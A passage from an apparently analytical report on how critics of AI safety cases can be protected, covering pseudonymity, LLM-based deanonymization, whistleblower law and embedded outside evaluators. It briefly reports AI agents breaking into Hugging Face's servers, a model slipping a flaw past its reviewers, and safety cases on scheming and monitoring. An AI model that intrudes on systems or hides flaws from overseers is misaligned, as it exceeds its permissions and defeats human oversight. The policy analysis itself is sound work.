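| Full anonymity | Good if the critique uses only published material | Depends entirely on the argument | The developer can publish a rebuttal but may have nobody to question | None |
| Lasting pseudonym | Weakens as posts accumulate | Can grow with a good record | Good if the account answers | Goes to the invented name |
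| Named editor, hidden author | Good if the editor can keep the secret | Depends on the editor's reputation | The editor passes on questions | None in public |
| Joint signature | No secrecy, but some safety in numbers | Readers can check every author | Full | Shared |

A critic who keeps the same pseudonym can build a record of responding to objections, which someone who posts anonymously only once can't do. Omega, for example, revised its recommendation about working at Conjecture after readers objected, and some of its members changed their opinion of a Redwood manager after a commenter defended him.

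But every new post also gives an investigator more evidence of who the writer is. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user's halves. They tuned the system so that about 90% of its matches were correct. It matched 3.1% of users whose two halves had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. A critic who keeps returning to the same few weaknesses in safety cases provides similar evidence, and being identified from one post exposes them as the writer of the rest.

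AI agents can also search for the person behind a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, and had an agent search the web for them for $1 to $4 each. It correctly identified 67%. These users had publicly linked their accounts to their real identities, so a careful critic should be harder to find. The agent also appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists it tried to identify from partly redacted interviews that Anthropic had published.

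An editor can check facts that readers can't. If an engineer claims that the developer ran ten tests and published one, the editor can ask to see the records. The editor can also tell readers that the engineer doesn't work for a competitor, which would meet much of the demand in *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* without revealing a name. This makes a trusted editor the best choice for many critiques that rely on private evidence. However, the developer can still draw up the same list of the 15 people who saw the redacted passage.

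The editor may also fail to keep the critic's identity secret. During the ICLR conference's 2026 review cycle, a fault in the reviewing platform exposed the names of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. Wang and Luo note that reports of harassment, intimidation and attempted bribery of reviewers followed. An editor could receive a subpoena, as the nonprofits that criticised OpenAI did, or depend on the developer for access or funding.

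Critics who sign jointly give up anonymity altogether. Signing with senior colleagues protects a junior researcher better against public attacks than against private retaliation. A developer that publicly punished ten signatories would attract attention, particularly if some of them were well known, but it could still quietly turn down the one doctoral student among them for a job.

A signed critique does give a student something to put on a CV, which matters more to them than to a professor with a hundred papers. Under the invented figures used earlier for retaliation, anonymity would save a junior researcher about six weeks' pay in expected losses. Each reviewer of DeepMind's safety case spent roughly three weeks on it. A junior reviewer who left their name off the paper would have lost credit for that work. If it was their first publication, that credit could easily have been worth more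 to their career than six weeks' pay.

A pseudonymous author can claim the work later, once they have a secure job, but a student needs the publication to get that job. An editor could privately confirm the authorship to an employer, which might help the student get a university post but would not help them get a job at the developer they had criticised.

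## What law and company policy protect

A critic who has lost their anonymity, or never had it, may still have the law on their side. That depends mostly on whom they work for, what they revealed and whom they told. Three invented critics help to show where the protection stops:

- An evaluation engineer at a frontier developer in California tells a regulator that the company's published safety case leaves out a test in which the model slipped a flaw past its reviewers.
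- The same engineer posts the same information on a public blog instead.
- A doctoral student argues, using only the published document, that its evidence is weak. A year later the developer turns the student down for a job.

Five laws and bills matter most to them.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to act | Court orders, legal fees |
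| Labor Code section 1102.5, California | Any employee | A breach of federal, state or local law | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to act | Damages, legal fees, a penalty of up to $10,000 |
| Labor Law section 740, New York | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body | Reinstatement, back pay, penalties |
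| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | A breach of federal law connected with AI, a failure to respond to a serious danger, or a security weakness | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, through Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, trainees and some job applicants | A breach of the AI Act | The employer or an authority, and sometimes the public | Interim relief and compensation under national law |

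### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), reserves its special protections for a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The definition clearly covers an engineer who tests models for deception, but not a colleague in sales who happens to discover that a result is missing from a safety case.

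That colleague can rely on section 1102.5, an older law that covers every kind of business. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), which comments on a report to the state, summarises the law as protecting public and private employees who report violations of any federal, state or local law. Section 1102.5 does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. This used to be a serious gap, because a company could publish a poor safety case without obviously breaking any law.

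SB 53 narrowed the gap indirectly. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. An employee who reports a misleading safety case may therefore be reporting a violation of state law, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who does that, whatever their job. SB 53 exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. A safety case that is only badly reasoned would often qualify for this exception, but one that omits a known bad result would be less likely to.

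SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. Many serious concerns fall below that threshold. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and blamed sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Child-safety concerns would rarely meet SB 53's definition, so she would probably have needed to point to a breach of some other law for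 protection.

An employee who qualifies has to show only that their report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action against them. The company must then meet a higher standard, showing by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway for legitimate reasons.

Suppose a developer fires the engineer three weeks after the report and blames missed deadlines. A judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the report contributed to the firing, and a 65% chance that the company would have fired the engineer anyway. The engineer has proved enough, because 60% is more likely than not. The company's 65% would also meet that standard, but its defence requires "clear and convincing" evidence, which is a much higher one. Courts don't attach a number to it, but 65% would probably fall short, so the engineer would win.

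A judge can also order temporary relief, such as reinstating the engineer, once there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct will frighten other covered employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. Temporary relief could matter more than eventual damages if the engineer's visa depends on the job.

SB 53 also requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. The company must send the person monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports every quarter with its directors and officers, except any accused in them. This process hides the engineer's name, but the content of the report can still help identify them. If 15 people knew about the missing test, the company has the same 15 suspects it would have had after an anonymous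 blog post.

### The federal bill

A broader bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, has been before Congress for more than 18 months. It has three sponsors from each party, led by the Republican Chuck Grassley. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee in support of the bill. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still pending on 5 November, and it does not appear to have passed by early December.

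The bill will lapse if it does not pass before a new Congress begins in January. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The original sponsors included three Democrats, so the change of majority would not necessarily prevent a new version from passing, but someone would have to introduce it.

Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, think the bill's most important feature is that it protects employees who report dangers that break no law. They imagine a company whose internal tests show that users can get its new model to plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misdescribes the tests in public and releases the model. In mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold thought it highly uncertain whether any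 of this was illegal, and doubted that an employee who reported it to the government would have any recourse if fired.

The bill's wording may weaken this protection because it covers a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than the danger itself. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis from AIWI (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), recommends that Congress delete those words. It notes that no other federal whistleblower law contains them, and that an employer could cite almost any response as proof that the employee had no protection. In the engineer's case, the developer could say it had held two meetings about the bad result and added a filter. A court would then have to decide whether that response was appropriate before it considered retaliation.

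Gitau and colleagues also object that the bill covers only violations of federal law. The rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk is California law, so an engineer who reported a breach of it would have to rely on the part of the bill about dangers. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would set federal transparency rules for frontier developers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a sponsor's office expects the act to "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If the act passes, a misleading safety case might break federal law, but it is unclear what would happen to SB 53's protections for staff.

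The bill's double back pay could be less than what someone with a lot of unvested equity loses. An engineer who earns a salary of $300,000 and would have received $1 million of shares during a year out of work would get $600,000 if a court counted only the salary, and $2.6 million if it also counted the shares. Gitau and colleagues say the case law on unvested equity is unsettled, and want the bill to include such equity explicitly. Other compensation might cover part of the difference, but the engineer would have to win it.

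They would also have courts presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can show otherwise. This presumption would help employees in cases like the January 2026 dismissal, if the earlier objections counted as protected reports, but it would do much less for someone passed over for promotion two years after a report.

### New York and Europe

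New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets safety rules for frontier developers but does not appear to have a whistleblower chapter like SB 53's. Staff in New York have to use section 740 of the state's Labor Law instead. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) lists section 740 among the laws that people could use if a company fired them for raising AI concerns. Since 2022, it has protected anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken.

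Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer who learned that a company had hidden a bad test result from the authorities might well have an infringement to report.

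The directive protects many people the American laws leave out, including trainees, volunteers, shareholders and the staff of contractors. If an employee shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, a court presumes that the harm was retaliation, and the employer has to justify its actions. People who reported anonymously keep their protection if somebody later identifies them.

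The directive also protects some people who go public. They must normally have reported to an authority first, either directly or after reporting to their employer, and have seen no appropriate action within the time limit, which is usually three months and in some cases six. They can skip this step if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger, if reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation, or if it would probably achieve nothing, for instance because someone might destroy the evidence.

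Job applicants are protected only if they learned about the breach during recruitment. An applicant who was shown an unpublished test result in an interview would qualify, but someone who read the company's safety case before applying would not.

Many Google DeepMind researchers work in London, outside both California and the EU. A 1998 British law protects workers who report law-breaking or dangers to health and safety, but it covers public disclosure only under strict conditions.

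### The three critics

In California, SB 53 gives good protection to an engineer who reports to the Attorney General or federal authorities. It doesn't name the state's Office of Emergency Services, although the same law has developers report safety incidents there. An engineer who wrote to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency but requires a suspected violation of law. This might be enough for a report about a misleading safety case, but not for one about a danger that the developer had described honestly.

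The engineer's report could still qualify for protection if it were mistaken, as long as the engineer had reasonable cause to believe it. For example, the developer might have left the test out because the software that ran it was broken, and have told only the team's manager.

If the engineer posts the same facts on a blog, they lose nearly all of this protection. Neither the two Californian laws nor the federal bill lists the public, journalists or campaign groups as recipients. The developer could fire the engineer for breaching confidentiality, probably lawfully, even if the post was accurate and the safety case badly misleading. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. In many cases, an engineer in the EU who reported to the authorities in January and heard nothing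 could post in May and keep their protection.

The doctoral student has no protection under any of these laws. They have never worked for the developer, and everything they wrote about was already public. The preamble to the EU directive excludes information that is fully available in the public domain, so the student would gain little even by sending the critique to a regulator before publishing it. The federal bill forbids blacklisting, but it protects only people who have worked for an AI company as employees or contractors and made a protected disclosure.

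Adding job applicants to the list would not solve the problem. A developer that rejects nearly all its qualified applicants can argue that it would almost certainly have rejected any given critic anyway, which is close to a ready-made defence under the "clear and convincing" standard. An applicant who was one of the last two candidates would have a much better claim, but most applicants never find out how close they came.

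The engineer could also criticise the published argument without revealing anything, for example in an internal memo arguing that the tests could not rule out deliberate failure. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" about a danger or a violation, and a court might decide that an opinion about a published document is not information. The engineer would then have weaker protection for correctly telling their own manager that the safety case doesn't make sense than for leaking a test result to the Attorney General.

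### Telling an outside evaluator

Developers increasingly invite outside evaluators to examine their safety arguments, but the law gives staff little reason to assume, as some may, that they can speak to these evaluators as freely as to a regulator. METR, one such evaluator, is a nonprofit, not a government authority, and its analysts have no power over a developer's employees.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, at the start of October 2026. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. The three said in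 an open letter that Balesni had been careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it outside the company.

OpenAI disputed this. Its research leaders said in a statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Neither side has published enough for outsiders to judge which account is right.

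Even if the researchers' account is right, SB 53 would not obviously protect what Korbak told METR. He might have a claim if he had raised the same concerns with a manager and could show that doing so contributed to his dismissal, but the conversation with METR would not count by itself.

METR's analysts have a similar gap in protection. Gitau and colleagues note that evaluators may see a developer report its test results selectively. They add that the federal bill doesn't appear to protect evaluators against the developer, because they work for a separate organisation, often under a partnership with no paid contract. They recommend extending the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public system or safety information under a written agreement.

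Congress has closed this kind of gap before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of public companies who report fraud against shareholders. Two lawmakers who wrote it complained in 2010 that the Labor Department's narrow reading had led to the dismissal of more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries that year, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers contractors' employees.

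### What companies have promised

The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked AI companies to go further than most of these laws. It had four requests:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away vested pay because of it.
- They should set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
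- They should let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Companies have made the most progress on the first request. OpenAI dropped the exit terms that had prompted it. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* not to use non-disparagement clauses in a way that could stop employees, candidates or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Covering candidates is unusual. But the promise would not have helped the doctoral student, because it only covers contracts and a hiring manager could still choose somebody else.

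California law now meets part of the second request by requiring large developers to offer covered employees an anonymous channel for raising concerns. What employees report goes to the company itself, but the signatories had wanted an independent organisation to receive the concerns as well. The dispute over Korbak's contact with METR suggests that this is still contentious.

Companies have done less to meet the other two requests. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, and Anthropic has since published a whistleblowing policy. Both give staff ways to report problems and forbid retaliation against people who use them in good faith. These protections do not amount to permission to publish an uninvited critique of the company's safety case, and no frontier developer appears to have promised to tolerate leaks of confidential safety information after internal channels have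 failed.

Published whistleblowing policies at least let outsiders compare companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the main developers in its AI Safety Index. Its assessment of whistleblowing covers whether a company has published its policy, how good the policy is and what is publicly known about the company's record. This could help someone choosing between two job offers.

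These ratings are a poor measure of whether staff trust the policy. The insiders who told AIWI that they distrusted their company's reporting system might still distrust it even if the policy were well drafted. The ratings also depend on cases that became public, so a company where everyone is too frightened to complain looks much like one where nobody has anything to complain about. They cover only people who work for the developer, so a company that quietly refused to hire anyone who had criticised its safety cases could still get an excellent grade.

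### Safe harbours for outside testers

Academics who break a developer's terms of use by testing its model need a different kind of protection. The developer could sue them or, much more easily, close their accounts.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* proposes that AI developers make two commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a developer would agree not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow its rules for reporting weaknesses. Under the technical safe harbour, it would agree not to suspend their accounts for that research. Developers can't easily tell a researcher from someone who wants to build a weapon, so the paper suggests that a trusted third party, such as a university, could vet researchers, or that developers could give suspended researchers a fair appeal.

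This would help an academic who suspects that a safety case relies on tests that were too easy and wants to run harder ones, and it could help a student with the same idea. It would not help the student in the example, who never used the model, or the engineer, whose problem is an employment contract.

Safe harbours are hard to use anonymously because a developer will not usually exempt an account from its rules without knowing that a genuine researcher is using it. A university that vets the researcher might keep their name from the developer, but the developer could still see which account ran the tests that later appeared in a critique.

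### Cheap laws and weak enforcement

Bullock and Arnold argue in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that whistleblower protection laws place very little burden on companies. A developer that never retaliates doesn't have to change anything, since the federal bill doesn't delay products or prescribe safety methods. They add that the people who build a model are often the only ones who know enough to recognise its dangers. Even in heavily regulated financial markets, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to at least 444 whistleblowers since 2012. The comparison slightly overstates what the AI bill would do, because the SEC pays people for useful information and the bill would only protect them.

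The strongest objection is that an employee with a grudge could take trade secrets, such as a description of a company's training methods, to a competitor and call it a safety warning. Bullock and Arnold accept that an overly broad law would allow this, and consider the limits on who may receive a disclosure a sensible answer. In their comments to California, they also recommended a dedicated government office or hotline, so that companies could expect officials to handle secrets carefully and whistleblowers could expect someone to act. SB 53 lets covered employees use an existing state hotline.

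The same limits reduce the harm from mistaken reports. If the engineer was wrong about the broken test, a private report would mean that the developer lost some time and had an uncomfortable conversation with officials. A public post could harm the company, and the colleagues who ran the test, before anyone had checked the claim.

Limits on who can receive reports make it harder for readers of safety cases to learn about problems, though. California exempts reports by covered employees from its public records law, and the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them each year, starting in 2027. The engineer's report might lead to an investigation or a corrected document, or it might sit in a file while everyone else keeps relying on the original safety case.

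Enforcement depends heavily on who is in office. Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, reports that SEC awards to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, and that the agency has given less priority to cases against companies that obstruct whistleblowers. It says one explanation for the fall is closer scrutiny of claims, some of them frivolous. Debevoise still tells companies to take whistleblowers seriously, partly because employees can sue under state law without waiting for a federal agency.

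The fines are also small relative to the companies' revenue. Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek a penalty for a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. For a developer with yearly revenue of $40 billion, that is 0.0025% of revenue. Gitau and colleagues would let the federal government fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $400 million for the same developer. The bill currently has no fine for retaliation, so a company that lost a case would owe money only to the person it had punished.

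## Review arrangements that reduce the critic's exposure

An employee who volunteers an objection to a safety case may have to explain why they were looking for problems, whereas a reviewer assigned to find faults does not. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside reviewers work inside their companies. How much this protects the reviewers depends on the terms, because a developer that selects its own reviewers can decline to select critical ones again.

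### Finding fault as a job

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports a review whose aim was to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. This aim counters confirmation bias among the safety case's authors, and it may also protect the reviewer. If everyone knows that a reviewer is supposed to argue against the safety case, a severe objection is no sign of disloyalty, and managers cannot easily complain that the reviewer should not have read the test logs.

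But an assigned critic can still come under pressure. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor who has to decide whether a robotaxi is safe enough for public roads. The assessor's boss, the head of engineering, will get a huge bonus if the launch is on time, and threatens to fire any assessor who refuses to sign off and ruin their reputation in the industry. Koopman counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are competent and have no substantial incentive, apart from their professional duty, to reach a particular verdict. An employee whose shares would lose much of their value if a launch slipped would fail that test, even if they were honest.

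### One review from appointment to publication

METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research and found the evidence inadequate. The review shows where a developer can put pressure on a reviewer.

Anthropic chose METR and asked it to review one section of a longer report. A developer can influence a verdict before the review starts, by inviting a reviewer it expects to be lenient or by leaving the weakest part of its argument out of the review. Payment can add to the pressure. METR has donors, but a reviewer that depended on developers' fees would have to consider how a critical verdict might affect its future income.

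The work began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic sent METR an unpublished document containing an internal review of the report, the staff survey questions and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR could also draw on material from its previous review, including answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public sabotage report. An outsider with only the published report could not have known that the lowest answer on the survey was "below 50%", although Anthropic still decided which documents to send METR.

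Reviewers can check a developer's account by interviewing its staff. During the 2025 pilot, METR had Anthropic confirm or deny a list of assumptions about its models, then asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. Private contact gives a sole interviewee little protection, because the company can easily guess who said what.

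METR got more from written questions. Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report, without any employee having to volunteer the correction.

METR also knew what Anthropic had hidden from the public in 2025, because it saw the report both with and without redactions. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on four points:

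- what kind of information the company had removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons were good ones
- whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements

METR thought the redactions were reasonable on balance. It asked Anthropic to summarise the information it had removed about differences between models. Readers of the final report learned that METR had seen an estimate of how much more computing power went into Opus 4, but they didn't get the number.

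Knowing what is behind the redactions also strengthens a critic's position. A developer can tell an academic that the hidden evidence answers their objection, and the academic has no way to respond, but it can't say that to METR, which has seen the redacted material. In the 2026 review, however, Anthropic had summarised private evidence instead of redacting it, so METR had no specific redactions to assess, and it did not examine whether leaving out the rest was justified. A developer can therefore avoid an argument about redactions by writing less down.

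Anthropic then had about a month to dispute METR's objections before the text was final. METR sent it a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. Correction and influence can be hard to tell apart over a month of discussion. METR dealt with this by publishing both versions, so that readers could see what the original report had got wrong.

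A non-disclosure agreement also let Anthropic redact sensitive information before publication. METR could tell readers about any redactions, but Anthropic made none. Anthropic also had a general power to veto the review. Throughout, it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, which would have made the veto awkward to use because people would have asked what had happened to the review. A reviewer who must keep even the existence of the work secret lacks this protection. METR said it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. It had already come close to this in its *Frontier Risk Report*, where the four companies could withhold private evidence but, according to METR, had no editorial control.

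When METR published its negative verdict on 8 May, the public had already been using the model for months, and the arrangement did not oblige Anthropic to act on the verdict. Koopman asks whether a company treats a negative assessment as a veto, as a list of problems to fix before launch, or as advice that managers can ignore. He sees value in requiring a positive assessment before release, because managers under pressure to launch would then push their teams to pass it. That could work well for engineering, but it would make the reviewer's position harder. If a verdict could delay a product worth billions of dollars, managers would have a much stronger reason to pressure the reviewer or look for another.

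### What the DeepMind reviewers recommended

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no access to confidential evidence. They recommended that future reviews be open wherever possible, even if some evidence has to stay secret. A developer that withholds evidence should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders under controlled conditions.

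Suppose the developer of the coding model has logs showing that its reviewers caught every flaw the model tried to hide, but publishing the logs would reveal how its monitoring works. The developer could say in the safety case that claim 3 relies partly on unpublished monitoring logs, and let two outside reviewers read them on site. A student could then object, without seeing the logs or needing anyone to leak them, that they don't support the claim even if they are accurate. The two reviewers could check whether the logs are accurate.

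They also recommended that developers write safety cases in a no-blame culture, where people accept challenge as healthy. Developers can easily endorse such a culture, but it is hard to verify from outside. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, wrote afterwards that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He is not a neutral witness, but if he is right about their fear, a written promise of a no-blame culture would not have reassured them.

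In their last recommendation on authorship, the reviewers said the organisation should take responsibility for a safety case and act as its author. DeepMind's case had named authors, led by Mary Phuong, so anyone who criticised its reasoning was also criticising the work of people who might later sit on a hiring panel. If the company were the author, a critic would be less likely to antagonise a particular person.

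Organisations can sign reviews too, but this protects reviewers less, because the developer still knows who did the work. The organisation can also pay a lawyer, answer hostile posts and refuse to remove an analyst the developer dislikes. However, a review signed only by the organisation denies junior reviewers credit and can hide disagreement. If one member of a team thinks the verdict is too soft, readers will not know unless the team prints a dissent.

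### Two sets of independence rules

ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, sets levels of independence between safety reviewers and the people whose work they check. The reviewer may need to be a different person, on a different team, or in a different department. Koopman thinks these levels assume too much about how companies behave, since someone in another department may still have the same chief executive and hold the same kind of shares.

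According to Koopman's summary of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, reviewers must disclose possible conflicts of interest and the basis for their claim to competence. They must not have worked on the system, and their chain of management must be sufficiently separate from the design team's. For life-critical systems, an outside body must also accredit their independence. Koopman adds that a consultant can help a company prepare for an assessment or carry out the assessment, but loses independence by doing both.

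Even METR might have trouble meeting that last rule. It disclosed in a footnote that, before the 2025 review formally began, a few of its staff had given Anthropic informal feedback, as individuals, on early drafts of the report METR later assessed. Giving casual comments is very different from writing the argument, but the field has so few experts that the people best able to review a safety case have often already talked to the people who wrote it.

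Brundage and colleagues focus more on the market for reviews than on the individual reviewer. They want auditors to disclose financial relationships, and they want standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also want a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Finally, they propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit that could hold auditors to account, for example by revoking their accreditation. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies.

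The two approaches would catch different problems. UL 4600 would require an assessor to disclose being married to the head of engineering. Brundage and colleagues' rules are better suited to catching an audit firm that has no personal ties to a developer but gives generous verdicts because it wants to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to give their full, unredacted reports to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. That would make a negative verdict harder for executives to hide, even if the public saw only a summary.

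Some of the proposal's contributors have a stake in it because they are on the staff of METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would all gain work if audits became normal. But stricter rules on independence would bind those organisations too.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

In September 2026, Amodei promised that independent evaluators inside Anthropic would have employee-level access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Publication was a sticking point in the negotiations over terms that followed. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they were worried about trade secrets. A source told Reuters that Anthropic later became more open in the talks.

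On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This should make it much safer for an employee to talk to METR than if the company had never mentioned such conversations.

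OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Apollo's published terms are the most detailed of the four. The table compares them with Anthropic's terms for METR and for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access.

| | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
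| What reviewers see | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | What they need for one narrow investigation | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| Who controls publication | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Anthropic, which must approve | Apollo, subject to redactions of confidential information |
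| What they can say about gaps | METR can publicly question a redaction | Whatever Anthropic approves | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Apollo is due to have six people at OpenAI for four months. If they all work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times what the review of DeepMind's safety case took. They will test four claims, including whether OpenAI's training gave its models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. OpenAI describes the embedded assessments as complementing its safety cases, so Apollo will be doing close to the same work as an uninvited critic, but with far better evidence.

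Its terms are less encouraging for OpenAI's staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an engineer can't use this route to point out a missing test confidentially. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

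Apollo is also subject to a rule about what it learns in conversation, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo can publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that the monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs without mentioning the conversation. If it had to ask OpenAI for confirmation instead, the company would learn that somebody had talked, and if only five people knew about the gap, it might work out who.

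Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams. The company could use this power to retaliate against a named critic by rejecting an analyst who had criticised it while accepting their colleagues. Nobody appears to have reported a case of this. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the magazine's description of the terms largely agrees with NPR's. Zvi welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but argued that the programme fell short of what Altman had promised.

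The time reviewers get can matter as much as their access. When METR and Redwood Research staff investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack, they had two days on site at first and eventually six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A developer can also delay publication after a review. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. That makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but there is less reason to delay publishing a gap in an argument, which gives attackers much less to work with.

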